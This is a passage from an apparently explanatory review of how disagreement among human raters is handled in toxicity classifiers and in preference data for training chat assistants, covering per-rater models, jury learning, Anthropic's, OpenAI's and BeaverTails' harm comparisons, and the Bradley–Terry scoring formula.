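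The multi-task model gained about two points but missed more of the hateful posts, finding 60 per cent of them compared with the baseline's 69 per cent. About half of the baseline's flags were false alarms, and the multi-task model made fewer. The two models disagreed on 1,945 posts, and in 80 per cent of these cases only the baseline flagged the post. The multi-task model was often right not to flag these posts, as with "Are the democrats guilty of treason?". But it also missed "It's OK to be a Nazi!!", which every rater had called hateful, because only 44 per cent of its heads predicted "hate".

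Overall, the multi-task model agreed with the majority label in about 65 per cent of the disputes. A baseline with a stricter threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement, since it would also have flagged fewer posts. The difference between the multi-label and multi-task models may also come from the number of posts flagged, because the multi-label model flagged even fewer.

### Mixed results for emotions

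The second test used GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit posts in which 82 raters had marked the emotions they recognised, with three to five raters per post. The researchers trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each of six emotions. They repeated the test with only the 53 raters who had given more than 1,000 answers. The figures are F1 scores measured against the majority label.

| Emotion | Baseline, all raters | Multi-task, all raters | Baseline, 53 raters | Multi-task, 53 raters |
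|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 40.38 | 39.01 | 41.95 | 42.75 |
| Disgust | 38.79 | 38.31 | 37.72 | 35.77 |
| Fear | 58.96 | 54.97 | 57.68 | 58.58 |
| Joy | 47.80 | 49.53 | 47.45 | 46.26 |
| Sadness | 49.22 | 50.36 | 47.55 | 48.00 |
| Surprise | 40.96 | 38.97 | 39.44 | 40.22 |

With all the raters, the multi-task model did worse than the baseline on four of six emotions and averaged 45.2, compared with 46.0 for the baseline. With the 53 busiest raters, it did better on four, but both models averaged 45.3. Most of the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

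Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues summarise their seven tests, one on hate speech and six on emotions, as showing the "same or better performance". That is a little generous, because only the hate speech result clearly improved and the other six were roughly level. They also write that the multi-task model does significantly better when each head has enough examples, but its largest gain with the 53 raters was 0.9 points. Predicting raters separately didn't help Muhumuza and colleagues with disputed posts either. The case for predicting raters individually therefore can't rest on better majority labels alone.

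Some heads learned little from the emotion data because their raters had supplied few examples of some emotions. Raters marked fear in only 1.6 per cent of their answers on average, so a typical rater with 1,000 answers would supply 16 examples of it. Six of the 82 raters had given fewer than 100 answers, and some had never marked a particular emotion in the training data.

### Finding disputed comments

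A program that predicts every rater's answer also predicts how much the raters will disagree. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues measure this by the variance of the answers:

variance = (number of 1s × number of 0s) / (number of answers)²

The formula gives (3 × 2) / 25 = 0.24 for both B and C in the invented table, close to the maximum of 0.25 for an even split, and 0 for A and D. It depends only on the vote share, so it shows that B and C are disputed but not that the two sides have swapped places.

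The researchers calculated the variance of the predicted answers and the real ones, and checked how well the two correlated. They compared this with two common measures of a classifier's uncertainty. One is the probability the classifier assigns to its own answer. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats the prediction with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the result changes. On the Gab posts, the variance from all three new designs matched the raters' disagreement better than either measure did. The multi-task model also did better on the emotions, except for joy when all the raters were included.

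But predicting individual raters may be unnecessary for this purpose. The researchers also trained a program to predict the variance without predicting anybody's answers. Its correlation with real disagreement was 0.47, similar to that of the multi-label and multi-task models. A developer who has only vote shares could train the same program. The correlation is moderate partly because three answers can only have a variance of 0 or 0.22, no matter how divided the wider pool is.

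A platform could use predicted variance to choose which posts to send to human moderators. For the multi-task model on Gab, the variance averaged 0.049 when the model's verdict matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't. With 18 heads, those averages correspond to roughly one and four dissenting heads, respectively. Reviewing the high-variance posts would catch many errors, but not the few on which nearly all the heads agreed.

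The researchers also suggest changing very uncertain "not hateful" verdicts to "hateful", which they say are very likely to be mistakes. Their averages don't establish this. Predicted variance was higher for hateful posts that the model missed (0.141) than for harmless posts that it correctly passed (0.040), but the model's precision and recall imply about 23 correctly passed posts for every missed one. Even if only a small proportion of the harmless posts were uncertain, they could outnumber the missed ones, so it would be safer to have a moderator review the uncertain verdicts.

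### What a dataset has to contain

Most datasets rated by several people can't be used with this method, because their publishers release only a majority label or a percentage for each item. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues ask publishers to release each rater's labels where possible, anonymously and with the raters' consent. They also ask dataset builders to collect enough answers from each person. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021), by the same three researchers, had already argued for releasing these labels.

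Other researchers can check whose views a combined label reflects only if they have the rater-level labels. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites the 2021 paper for the finding that combined labels match white raters' opinions more closely than Black raters', because typical pools contain few Black raters.

Publishing each rater's answers also risks revealing who the raters are. Even if raters are listed by number instead of name, someone who knows that a particular person took part may be able to recognise their answers, especially in a pool of 18. Personal details make this easier. Fleisig and colleagues worked with data that included raters' demographics and their answers to a short survey about the internet. Fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct combinations of these details belonged to more than one rater, so the combination could identify most raters. The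 data also linked these details to raters' opinions about race, religion and sexuality.

Even with complete data, a program cannot reliably predict an answer that the rater might not repeat. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2025 study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25 per cent of the time across four language tasks.

Once a program predicts each rater's answers, a developer can also ignore some raters. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues warn against weighting the heads purely to predict the majority better, because heads whose predictions often differ from the majority would lose influence. Yet they also propose keeping only the best-performing heads, or applying MACE, which estimates how often each rater guesses, to the predictions. If "best" means closest to the majority label, either step could cause the same problem. On the invented table, R4's and R5's heads would be dropped first.

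### Grouping raters who agree

Training a separate head for each rater is practical for 18 people but less so for the more than 8,000 who rated one of Jigsaw's datasets. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggested grouping raters who tend to agree and training one head per group. Belay and colleagues tested this in 2026 as part of a study of 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotions and whether a text is positive or negative.

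Their method needs only anonymous rater ID numbers. For most datasets, it calculates Cohen's kappa for every pair of raters, using the items both judged, and treats 1 − kappa as the distance between them. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the raters into a fixed number of groups, usually three. The majority within each group sets that group's label for an item, with an extra rater to break ties. The researchers train a program to predict each group's label, then take a majority vote of the groups.

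They don't use clustering when every rater has judged every item, as in the invented table, but the table can still illustrate how it works. R1, R2 and R3 are at distance 0 from one another and at distance 1 from R4 and R5, who also agree perfectly. With two groups, the votes on B and C are tied at one each, because each group gets one vote whatever its size. Belay and colleagues recommend an odd number of groups to avoid ties, but a third group here would have to split raters who gave identical answers. Splitting R1, R2 and R3 would make B toxic by two votes to one, and splitting R4 and R5 would make it not toxic by the same margin. The verdict can therefore depend on the number of groups and how the algorithm forms them.

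Fifteen of the datasets had more raters than ratings per item, so clustering was possible. The multi-task design and the ensemble each did better with groups of raters than with individual raters on 11 of the 15. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer.

| Dataset | Majority-label baseline | Multi-task, individual raters | Multi-task, groups |
|---|---|---|---|
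| Gab Hate Corpus | 47.4 | 71.9 | 73.6 |
| GoEmotions | 46.0 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| Nigerian Pidgin, positive or negative | 23.5 | 25.1 | 62.5 |
| Igbo, hate speech | 83.7 | 88.2 | 84.0 |

These gains are less impressive than they look. A program that called every Gab post harmless would score about 47.5, so the baseline had apparently learned almost nothing about hate speech. The baselines for Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese also scored about the same as a program that always gave the most common answer. For GoEmotions, the researchers took the scores for individual raters from the 2021 study, which used BERT, but trained their own programs on a newer language model, so some of the improvement may come from that model.

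Clustering saves computing time and gives a program more examples to learn from when individual raters have judged few items. But it doesn't always even out the data. In the Nigerian Pidgin dataset, one group had labels for about 9,700 of the 11,207 training items and another for only 1,266. More importantly, Belay and colleagues measured success by how well the programs predicted the original majority label, so their results provide little evidence about whether the groups preserve minority views. A rater who is outnumbered within a group loses influence there too.

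### A jury of predicted raters

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, kept thousands of raters separate using a method from recommender systems, which estimate how much a customer will like a film from the ratings of that customer and of similar people. Their program stores 32 numbers for each rater, called an embedding, and further embeddings for characteristics such as race, gender and political affiliation. It combines these with a language model's representation of the comment to predict the rater's answer. Xu and Jurgens note that embeddings, unlike separate heads, can handle thousands of raters who have each given few answers.

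The data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a 2021 study by Kumar and colleagues. Five raters, from a pool of 17,280, scored each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). Most raters judged about 20 comments. If a score of 1 or more counts as toxic, two raters of the same comment disagreed 35.9 per cent of the time. According to Gordon and colleagues, Kumar's team had already made individual predictions much more accurate by adding a fixed correction for each rater, which suggests that differences in strictness explain much of the disagreement.

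Gordon and colleagues tested their program on 5,000 new comments. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from individual raters' scores by 0.90 points on average. The error fell to 0.81 for a version of the program that used only the raters' groups, and to 0.61 for the full program. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that group membership adds little once some of a person's own answers are available. The full program's error also varied less between groups. The ordinary classifier's average error was 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters, while the full program's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

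To get a verdict, a developer specifies a jury, for example six women and six men, or three Black women and nine people of any description. The program randomly draws raters who match from the dataset, predicts each one's score and averages the scores. It repeats this process many times (100 in the researchers' tests) and reports the median of the averages, so that one unusual jury has little effect.

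On the invented table, consider a jury of three raters like R4 and two like R1:

| Item | All five raters | Jury |
|---|---|---|
| A: a threat | toxic, 5 of 5 | toxic, 5 of 5 |
| B: in-group banter with a reclaimed slur | toxic, 3 of 5 | not toxic, 2 of 5 |
| C: a coded insult | not toxic, 2 of 5 | toxic, 3 of 5 |
| D: a bland remark | not toxic, 0 of 5 | not toxic, 0 of 5 |

The jury reverses both disputed verdicts, which no vote-share threshold could do, and leaves the others alone.

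Random draws matter because members of real groups disagree. Suppose 20 per cent of R4's group and 90 per cent of everyone else would call B toxic. A jury with three seats for the group and two for others would call B toxic in 41 per cent of draws. The typical verdict is "not toxic", but a developer who saw only that would not realise how close it was, so the program also reports how often the verdict changed between draws. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. For B in the table above, giving one of the group's three seats to another rater like R1 would reverse it.

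### The test with moderators

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 volunteer moderators... to design a twelve-person jury for an imaginary social media platform.

The moderators worked on Discord, Reddit or Twitch and received $40 each for completing the survey. They saw sample comments and allocated jury seats by race, gender and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries because two moderators had used the category "Other" to mean "anyone".

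The raters who labelled the original dataset were 74 per cent white. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white members and 31.5 times the proportion of non-binary members. Thirteen moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked.

For the people on these juries, the program's average error was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the ordinary classifier. Replacing the classifier with a jury changed an average of 13.6 per cent of its verdicts. The changes tended to affect comments that raters already disagreed about. Pairs of raters had disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time about comments whose verdicts changed, compared with 37.2 per cent for the others.

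However, the juries had different members from the original pool, and a different program predicted their answers. Some verdicts might have changed even if the jury had matched the original pool exactly, so we can't attribute the whole 13.6 per cent to the new members. A changed verdict also isn't necessarily a better one. The lower error shows that the verdicts represented the chosen jurors more faithfully, but it doesn't show that the moderators chose the right jurors.

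### Who chooses

One objection is that a developer could choose a jury to get the verdict it wants. Gordon and colleagues reply that every classifier already has a jury, made up of whoever rated its training data, and that it is better to choose one openly. This is a good reply, but explicit juries also make manipulation easier. A developer who recruits raters has to pay for their answers before seeing the result, whereas one with a jury program can quickly try many juries and keep the most convenient. A platform could guard against this by fixing the jury before anyone sees its verdicts on disputed comments.

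Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could, by accident or on purpose, leave a relevant group off the jury or put racists on it. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, letting outsiders try alternatives and giving those affected a way to object, as lawyers in American courts can when jurors are improperly excluded. In their hypothetical example, the owner of a news-sharing site and members of its community agree to reserve four of the twelve seats for people the subject concerns, such as women for articles about women's rights.

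The word "jury" may also make the verdicts seem more authoritative than they are. Real jurors hear arguments, question one another and sometimes change their minds. A predicted juror is an estimate based on about 20 answers from a person who takes no part in the decision. Gordon and colleagues warn that platforms might use juries to avoid blame, and insist that whoever deploys a classifier remains responsible for it.

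### Letting the comment determine the jury

Fleisig and colleagues object that the person who picks a jury may not recognise which group a comment attacks, or may pick jurors who confirm their own view. They automated the choice on the principle that the people a comment targets can usually best judge whether it harms them. One program identifies the targeted group, and another predicts how raters from that group would score the comment. If these programs worked perfectly on the invented table, they would use only the ratings of R4 and R5, and so pass B and flag C.

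The researchers used the same data from Kumar and colleagues, but described each rater in words instead of using a rater number. A description might say that the reader is a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree who has seen toxic comments online. The program received this description with the comment. The table shows the program's average error in predicting individual scores on the scale from 0 to 4.

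| Information about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Rater number | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and rater number | 0.74 |

Including each rater's ID number made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions worse, although it had helped Gordon and colleagues a great deal with the same data. This is probably because Fleisig and colleagues inserted the number into the text, where it means nothing to a language model, while Gordon and colleagues' jury program learned an embedding for each rater.

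For raters who belonged to the group that a comment targeted, the program's prediction of the group's average score was off by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a program that had no information about the raters. The method can also rely on the wrong raters. When the researchers checked 100 comments by hand, the first program had identified exactly the right groups for 58 per cent and at least some of them for 81 per cent. It most often left out groups defined by race. Comments that set one group against another are also a problem, because both groups may have a claim to judge them.

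Automation still involves a choice of jury, but it replaces a developer's decision about each community with one general rule, which is to let the targeted group decide. That rule suits a platform that wants to know whether a comment hurts the people it mentions. It is less suitable for a platform with a written policy, because members of the group may be no better than anyone else at judging whether a comment breaks the policy.

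### Predictions and stereotypes

Predicting each rater's answers reduces the risk of treating a group as a single person, but doesn't eliminate it. Twenty answers reveal little about a rater's opinion of a rare slur, so the program has to infer it from the answers of similar people. Gordon and colleagues recognise that this may erase unusual views, particularly in small groups. Their interface doesn't allow jurors from a group with too few raters to draw from, which avoids the worst guesses but leaves that group unrepresented.

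The written descriptions can also introduce stereotypes. Fleisig and colleagues chose words over codes partly so that the language model could use its existing associations about the experiences of different groups. Some of those associations may be accurate and others clichés, and a prediction for a Black conservative could reflect what the model has learned about Black people more than any Black conservative's answers. Accuracy also varied between groups. For transgender raters, the average error exceeded 1.24 points, so a jury that relied on their predicted answers would often misrepresent them.

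Researchers can ask raters for less personal information, which would make the raters harder to identify. Fleisig and colleagues found that a rater's race, the social media they used and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem predicted scores about as well as the full set of demographics. The finding needs confirmation, though, because some of the results from using a single fact are odd. A program that received only the rater's gender with the comment had an error of 1.0, worse than the 0.88 for a program with no information about the rater. Adding gender should not make a good predictor worse, so some of these differences probably come from the training runs.

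Fleisig and colleagues say that predicted answers are no substitute for including more people from minority groups. They suggest using the predictions to decide where real answers are most needed. If the program predicted that a targeted group would disagree with the majority about a comment, as it might for B or C, the developer could ask more members of that group to rate it, or leave the decision to them.

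## Harm comparisons in the training of chat assistants

The methods described so far need several people's answers to the same text, or at least answers that overlap. Developers of chat assistants have often worked with much less. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected harm comparisons and labelled each one with a single worker's choice.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Workers trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and the conversation continued from that reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Continuing from the worse reply let workers exploit the model's weaknesses fully, but the researchers came to believe that this had made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised other developers to continue from the better reply.

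In this design, each choice both labelled one reply as more harmful and decided where the conversation went next. Suppose a worker wants instructions for a burglary, and the model offers a vaguely cooperative reply and a pointless insult. The worker may pick the cooperative reply because it gives them more to build on. The dataset would then record that reply as more harmful than the insult.

Bai and colleagues left harm largely undefined, but they discussed difficult cases with their regular workers in a chat channel. One message suggested asking the model for important information and treating factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful. Workers who followed this advice applied a broader standard than those who looked only for insults and help with crimes.

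### Choosing workers by their writing

The researchers chose workers by reading samples of their conversations, not by testing their judgement. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of replies. They began with the most prolific workers, about 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They also hired people through the freelance platform Upwork, and about 30 workers eventually received tasks regularly.

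This approach has the advantage that nobody lost work for disagreeing with the researchers about harm. But there is little support for the guess that good writers are also good judges of harm. The researchers measured how well workers reviewed one another's comparisons, and the results were a poor match for the researchers' own spot checks of the same workers' conversations. The measure was noisy, so good writers may still have been good judges.

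The figure of 20 people covers conversations about helpfulness as well as harm. A wider group of workers mainly received the harm task, so the harm comparisons probably came from more people. In a survey of this wider group, 94 of 115 respondents were white and 10 were Black. Among the regular workers, 19 of 28 were white and one was Black. Few people in either group could have judged from experience whether a slur against Black people was meant in a friendly way.

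### From choices to 44,000 labels

Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and counted the rest equally, however strong the preference. This left about 44,000 harm comparisons, alongside 118,000 helpfulness comparisons.

Dropping the weakest choices removes many near-guesses, but it also discards evidence that two replies were about equally bad and gives decisive workers more influence. A cautious worker who marks 40 per cent of their choices as weak loses all of those labels, while one who always claims to be certain loses none.

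This could change the result. In the invented table, R1, R2 and R3 called both the threat (A) and the banter (B) toxic. If they saw little difference between the two, only R4's and R5's choices would remain in a comparison of A with B.

### Whether anyone judged a comparison twice

Bai and colleagues had some workers review each other's conversations, rating each choice between replies and the conversation as a whole. The researchers hoped to measure the quality of the data, but agreement between the original worker and the reviewer was a poor guide to it. Workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder.

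The researchers describe no step that combined the two judgements into one label. They therefore took no vote on a comparison, and pooled the judgements only by training the preference model on them.

### What 63 per cent agreement means

Bai and colleagues also compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' on about 320 examples. Average agreement was about 63 per cent, which they considered poor. This figure doesn't measure how often crowdworkers agreed with one another. The examples came from a set that mixed helpfulness and harm, and if the researchers drew them at random, only about 100 concerned harm.

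If both answers are equally likely, chance agreement is 0.5, which gives

kappa = (0.63 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.26

The researchers and workers would agree just as often if the answer were obvious to both in 26 per cent of comparisons and each chose at random in the rest.

We can also estimate accuracy if we assume that every comparison has a correct answer, that both sides are equally accurate and that they err independently. They then agree when both are right or both are wrong. If q is the probability of being right,

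q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63

and q is about 0.75. If the researchers were always right instead, the workers would be right only 63 per cent of the time. And if the two sides simply had different standards, the figure would say nothing about accuracy. The researchers might consistently consider help with a crime worse than an insult, while many workers thought the opposite.

With 320 comparisons, sampling error alone could also move the figure by about five percentage points in either direction. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their preference model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

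The largest preference model learned from the workers' choices, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that at least some of the disagreement was random error, which would partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the margin was small.

### InstructGPT's higher figure

OpenAI reported higher agreement among the roughly 40 contractors whose judgements it used to train its assistant InstructGPT. They agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

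The two figures are not directly comparable, since one describes contractors' agreement with each other and the other describes workers' agreement with researchers. OpenAI had also selected its contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75 per cent, and gave them detailed instructions. Its contractors also had a different task, ranking between four and nine responses by overall quality. Such a group may well contain pairs that are easy to order. During training they gave helpfulness priority over harmlessness, so the figure of 72.6 per cent is weak evidence of how far they would have agreed on harm.

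Screening can't explain the whole difference, however. A separate group of contractors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with one another even more often, 77.3 per cent of the time.

OpenAI at first asked contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response. It replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the response contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Anthropic's workers had to make the same kind of guess whenever they chose between an insult and dangerous advice.

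### One judgement or several

Bai and colleagues knowingly bet that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as good value as a smaller dataset with more checking. Ouyang and colleagues also had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, to save money.

A rough calculation shows what Anthropic would have gained by having each comparison judged more than once and taking the majority vote. It assumes a budget of 44,000 judgements, each with an independent 75 per cent chance of being right.

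| Judgements per comparison | Number of comparisons | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44,000 | 75% |
| 3 | about 14,700 | 84% |
| 5 | 8,800 | 90% |

Collecting five judgements per comparison instead of one raises label accuracy by 15 points, but the same number of judgements then covers only a fifth as many comparisons. A preference model can also learn despite a fair number of random errors. Suppose 400 comparisons each pair a refusal with burglary tips, and workers label 300 of them correctly. The model will still learn that the tips are more harmful, because the same pattern recurs many times. Collecting one judgement on each of many comparisons therefore makes sense when errors are random and the type of harm is common.

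There is some evidence that this approach worked. Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on pairs of answers that Anthropic researchers had written so that one was better. The model chose the better answer 86 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 75 per cent that another group had reported for people. OpenAI tested whether a preference model could predict the choices of raters it hadn't been trained on. It divided its contractors into five groups and left each group out of training in turn. The model predicted the choices of the contractors it was trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 per cent. But all the contractors came through the same two hiring channels and the same screening, so the result may not hold for people with very different standards.

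Single judgements work less well when raters disagree systematically. The five raters in the invented table would probably split over whether B or C is more toxic. With one rater per comparison, the recorded answer would depend on who judged the pair, and the label would look the same as one from a clear-cut comparison, such as between a threat and a bland remark.

Anthropic's design makes differences between workers' standards harder to detect because the person who wrote each conversation also judged it. If only one worker tested the model with reclaimed slurs, every label on that subject would reflect that worker's standard. The Measuring Hate Speech project avoided this problem by having different raters judge some of the same comments.

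A developer could collect one judgement for most comparisons and several for a small sample. Having five people judge 500 of the harm comparisons would have taken 2,500 judgements, less than 6 per cent of the total. This would have measured how far workers agreed about harm, which the 63 per cent figure does not. Ouyang and colleagues likewise suggest labelling examples several times to find out where contractors disagree. They add that the average preference may not be the right target in those cases, especially for text that mainly affects a minority group.

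### Separate judgements of harm and help

Raters for later datasets gave more information about each response. Bai and colleagues had found that a preference model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, probably because a thorough answer to a dangerous request is both helpful and harmful. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harm for the same responses.

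Crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including self-harm, privacy violation and animal abuse. They labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. A pair with a dangerous question could still be labelled safe if the answer dealt with the question well. Workers then ranked several answers to the same question, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

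The safe-or-unsafe label also provides the zero point that comparisons lack. Ji and colleagues trained a "cost model" to score harmful answers above zero and safe answers below it, and to score the more harmful answer in each pair higher. On test data, it put 95.6 per cent of answers on the correct side of zero, but ordered only 74.4 per cent of pairs as the raters had.

In the first version of BeaverTails, only one worker judged each answer. The larger version has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, an average of 3.34 judgements per pair. These repeated judgements make it possible to measure agreement among crowdworkers on harm comparisons. In the table below, kappa is calculated as if the two choices were equally likely, except for the safety label, where the calculation uses the actual proportions of safe and unsafe answers.

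| Source | Who is compared | Judgement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers | More helpful or more harmful, mixed | 63% | 0.26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors | Overall quality | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ji and colleagues | Crowdworkers | More helpful | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| Ji and colleagues | Crowdworkers | More harmless | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| Ji and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 0.63 |

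The workers who labelled BeaverTails agreed fairly well on whether an answer was harmful, but much less on which of two answers was worse. The low agreement on comparisons is surprising, because the rules required workers to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. Presumably, much of the disagreement was over pairs in which both answers were harmful or both were safe. The written categories evidently helped workers decide whether an answer was harmful, but not how harmful it was.

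Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately appeared to produce a better assistant. Ji and colleagues trained one version of a small language model on separate rankings for the two qualities and another on a single ranking that mixed them. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with the original model's. On harmlessness, the version with separate rankings won 82.6 per cent of the time and the version with the mixed ranking 68.6 per cent. On helpfulness, the figures were 85.6 and 65.1 per cent. The two versions also used different training procedures, so the rankings may not explain the whole gap.

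The researchers also trained a classifier for each of the 14 categories and tested two ways of combining the resulting probabilities into a measure of harm: taking the average or taking the highest. Assistants trained with the highest probability beat the original model on harmlessness 64.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.1 per cent for those trained with the average. An average can hide a serious problem in one category. For example, instructions for making a bomb might score near zero for animal abuse and most other categories, which would lower their average.

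### Levels of severity

Many of the same researchers then added a measure of how serious each harm was. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity:

- **Minor** harm has brief, limited effects on individuals, who recover without outside help.
- **Moderate** harm usually breaks the law. It may seriously hurt individuals or have limited effects on a group, and it calls for professionals or the government to step in.
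- **Severe** harm often affects whole groups, lasts a long time and requires a national or international response.

These levels address a weakness of yes-or-no labels, which don't distinguish an insult from an attack plan. But they measure expected damage rather than offence, so raters have to predict what will happen if somebody acts on the answer. OpenAI dropped its question about potential harm because it required much the same speculation.

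The new dataset also allowed a fairer test of separate judgements, because raters provided both separate and mixed comparisons for it. The researchers trained three small models with each kind of comparison. Separate judgements raised the win rate on harmlessness by 0.4, 5.4 and 5.7 percentage points, a smaller advantage than in BeaverTails. The training procedure still differed between the two versions of each model.

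A comparison of classifiers on the same data illustrates the difference between toxicity and harm. Perspective caught only 11 per cent of the unsafe answers, which is unsurprising because much dangerous advice is polite. Llama Guard 2, which Meta built to check chatbot conversations, caught 87 per cent. A classifier trained on PKU-SafeRLHF caught 94 per cent, but it had an advantage because the test answers came from the same dataset.

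People and AI labelled PKU-SafeRLHF together, and its developers credit this with making the labels more consistent than those in BeaverTails. Some of the extra consistency may come from raters accepting the AI's suggestions, a tendency Munir and colleagues describe.

### Many people judging the same response

A single judgement can't show whether a rater misunderstood the task or held a different standard. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) investigated this with the 350 DICES conversations that every rater had judged. For each rater, they trained a simple program to predict "unsafe" judgements from the concepts in a conversation, such as a false claim or a change of subject. They then compared its rules with those of a program trained on experts' labels.

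Raters had three reasons for calling a response unsafe when the experts called it safe. Some blamed the response for something harmful that the user had said, although the instructions asked only about the response. Others thought the model should have refused or corrected the user instead of changing the subject. A third group objected to friendly follow-up questions about harmful topics. Oesterling and colleagues regard blaming the response for the user's words as a misunderstanding, and the other two as gaps in the instructions.

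Misplaced blame should matter less in a harm comparison, because both replies follow the same message from the user. The other two reasons could easily change which reply a worker chooses. One worker might consider a change of subject safer, while another might prefer a blunt correction.

Some of the apparent misunderstandings may be careless answers. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for low-quality work.

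Their programs can also learn only reasons to call something unsafe, so they could represent R4's and R5's objection to the coded insult but not their reasons for accepting the banter. The researchers suggest adding rules learned from under-represented groups to those learned from the majority. In the invented table, this would flag the coded insult but leave the banter flagged too, so it would reflect only half of what R4 and R5 think.

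### Language models as raters

Developers now define harm in written safety policies or "constitutions", which both people and language models apply when labelling training data. Language models are also common as raters in evaluation. *BeaverTails* used GPT-4 to compare assistants in 2023. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) follows a written rubric from the BeaverTails research group but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-5.1.

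A model rater makes it easier to see and change the standard. Oesterling and colleagues told GPT-4o to treat content about weapons as safe in one test and content about drugs as safe in another, and the resulting labels differed as expected. A developer who wanted the same change from human raters would have to retrain them and pay for new labels. But a model rater also gives much more power to whoever writes its instructions, because one sentence can change thousands of labels.

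Model raters that follow the same written principles may still disagree, because the principles need interpretation. Oesterling and colleagues quote a principle that asks for outputs to encourage "a sense of brotherhood", and making this precise involves a choice of values.

They also had five language models label answers from one BeaverTails category (drugs, weapons and banned substances) as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three small Qwen models, so stronger recent models might agree more often.

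From this result, the researchers estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people labelled BeaverTails again, reasoning that people probably disagree at least as much as models do. BeaverTails offers more direct evidence, since its human raters disagreed on about 18 per cent of safety labels across all categories. That falls within the range for the models, so these models were not clearly more consistent than people. Even close agreement between models would be weak evidence that their labels are right, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

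The older human comparisons also remain in use. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses both Bai and colleagues' data and a sample of PKU-SafeRLHF in its experiments. A 2022 comparison judged by only one worker can still influence a model trained four years later.

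## The voting rule inside a preference model

Even without a vote on each comparison, a preference model has to turn conflicting choices into one score per response, and the scoring formula determines whose choices prevail. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that under ideal conditions this formula works like the Borda count, an eighteenth-century election rule.

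### From choices to scores

Most preference models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If two responses a and b have the scores r(a) and r(b), the predicted probability that a rater prefers a is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. In a harm comparison, the less harmful response counts as the preferred one.

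Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, which is a sum over all recorded choices:

loss = Σ −log P(chosen response over rejected response)

A choice adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the chosen response one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose X over Y and the model is fitted only to this comparison. The loss is then lowest when X scores log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points above Y, and the model correctly predicts that 60 per cent prefer X.

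The usual reading of the formula is that each response has one true score, which raters perceive with some random error. Under this reading, a rater with a different standard looks like one who makes mistakes, as in the Dawid–Skene model.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the preference model. The rater's identity is one example. Gordon and colleagues' jury program receives it, but an ordinary preference model receives only the conversation and the responses. The question the rater was asked can also be hidden context, because a model trained on both Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and its harm comparisons has no direct information about which question the rater was answering.

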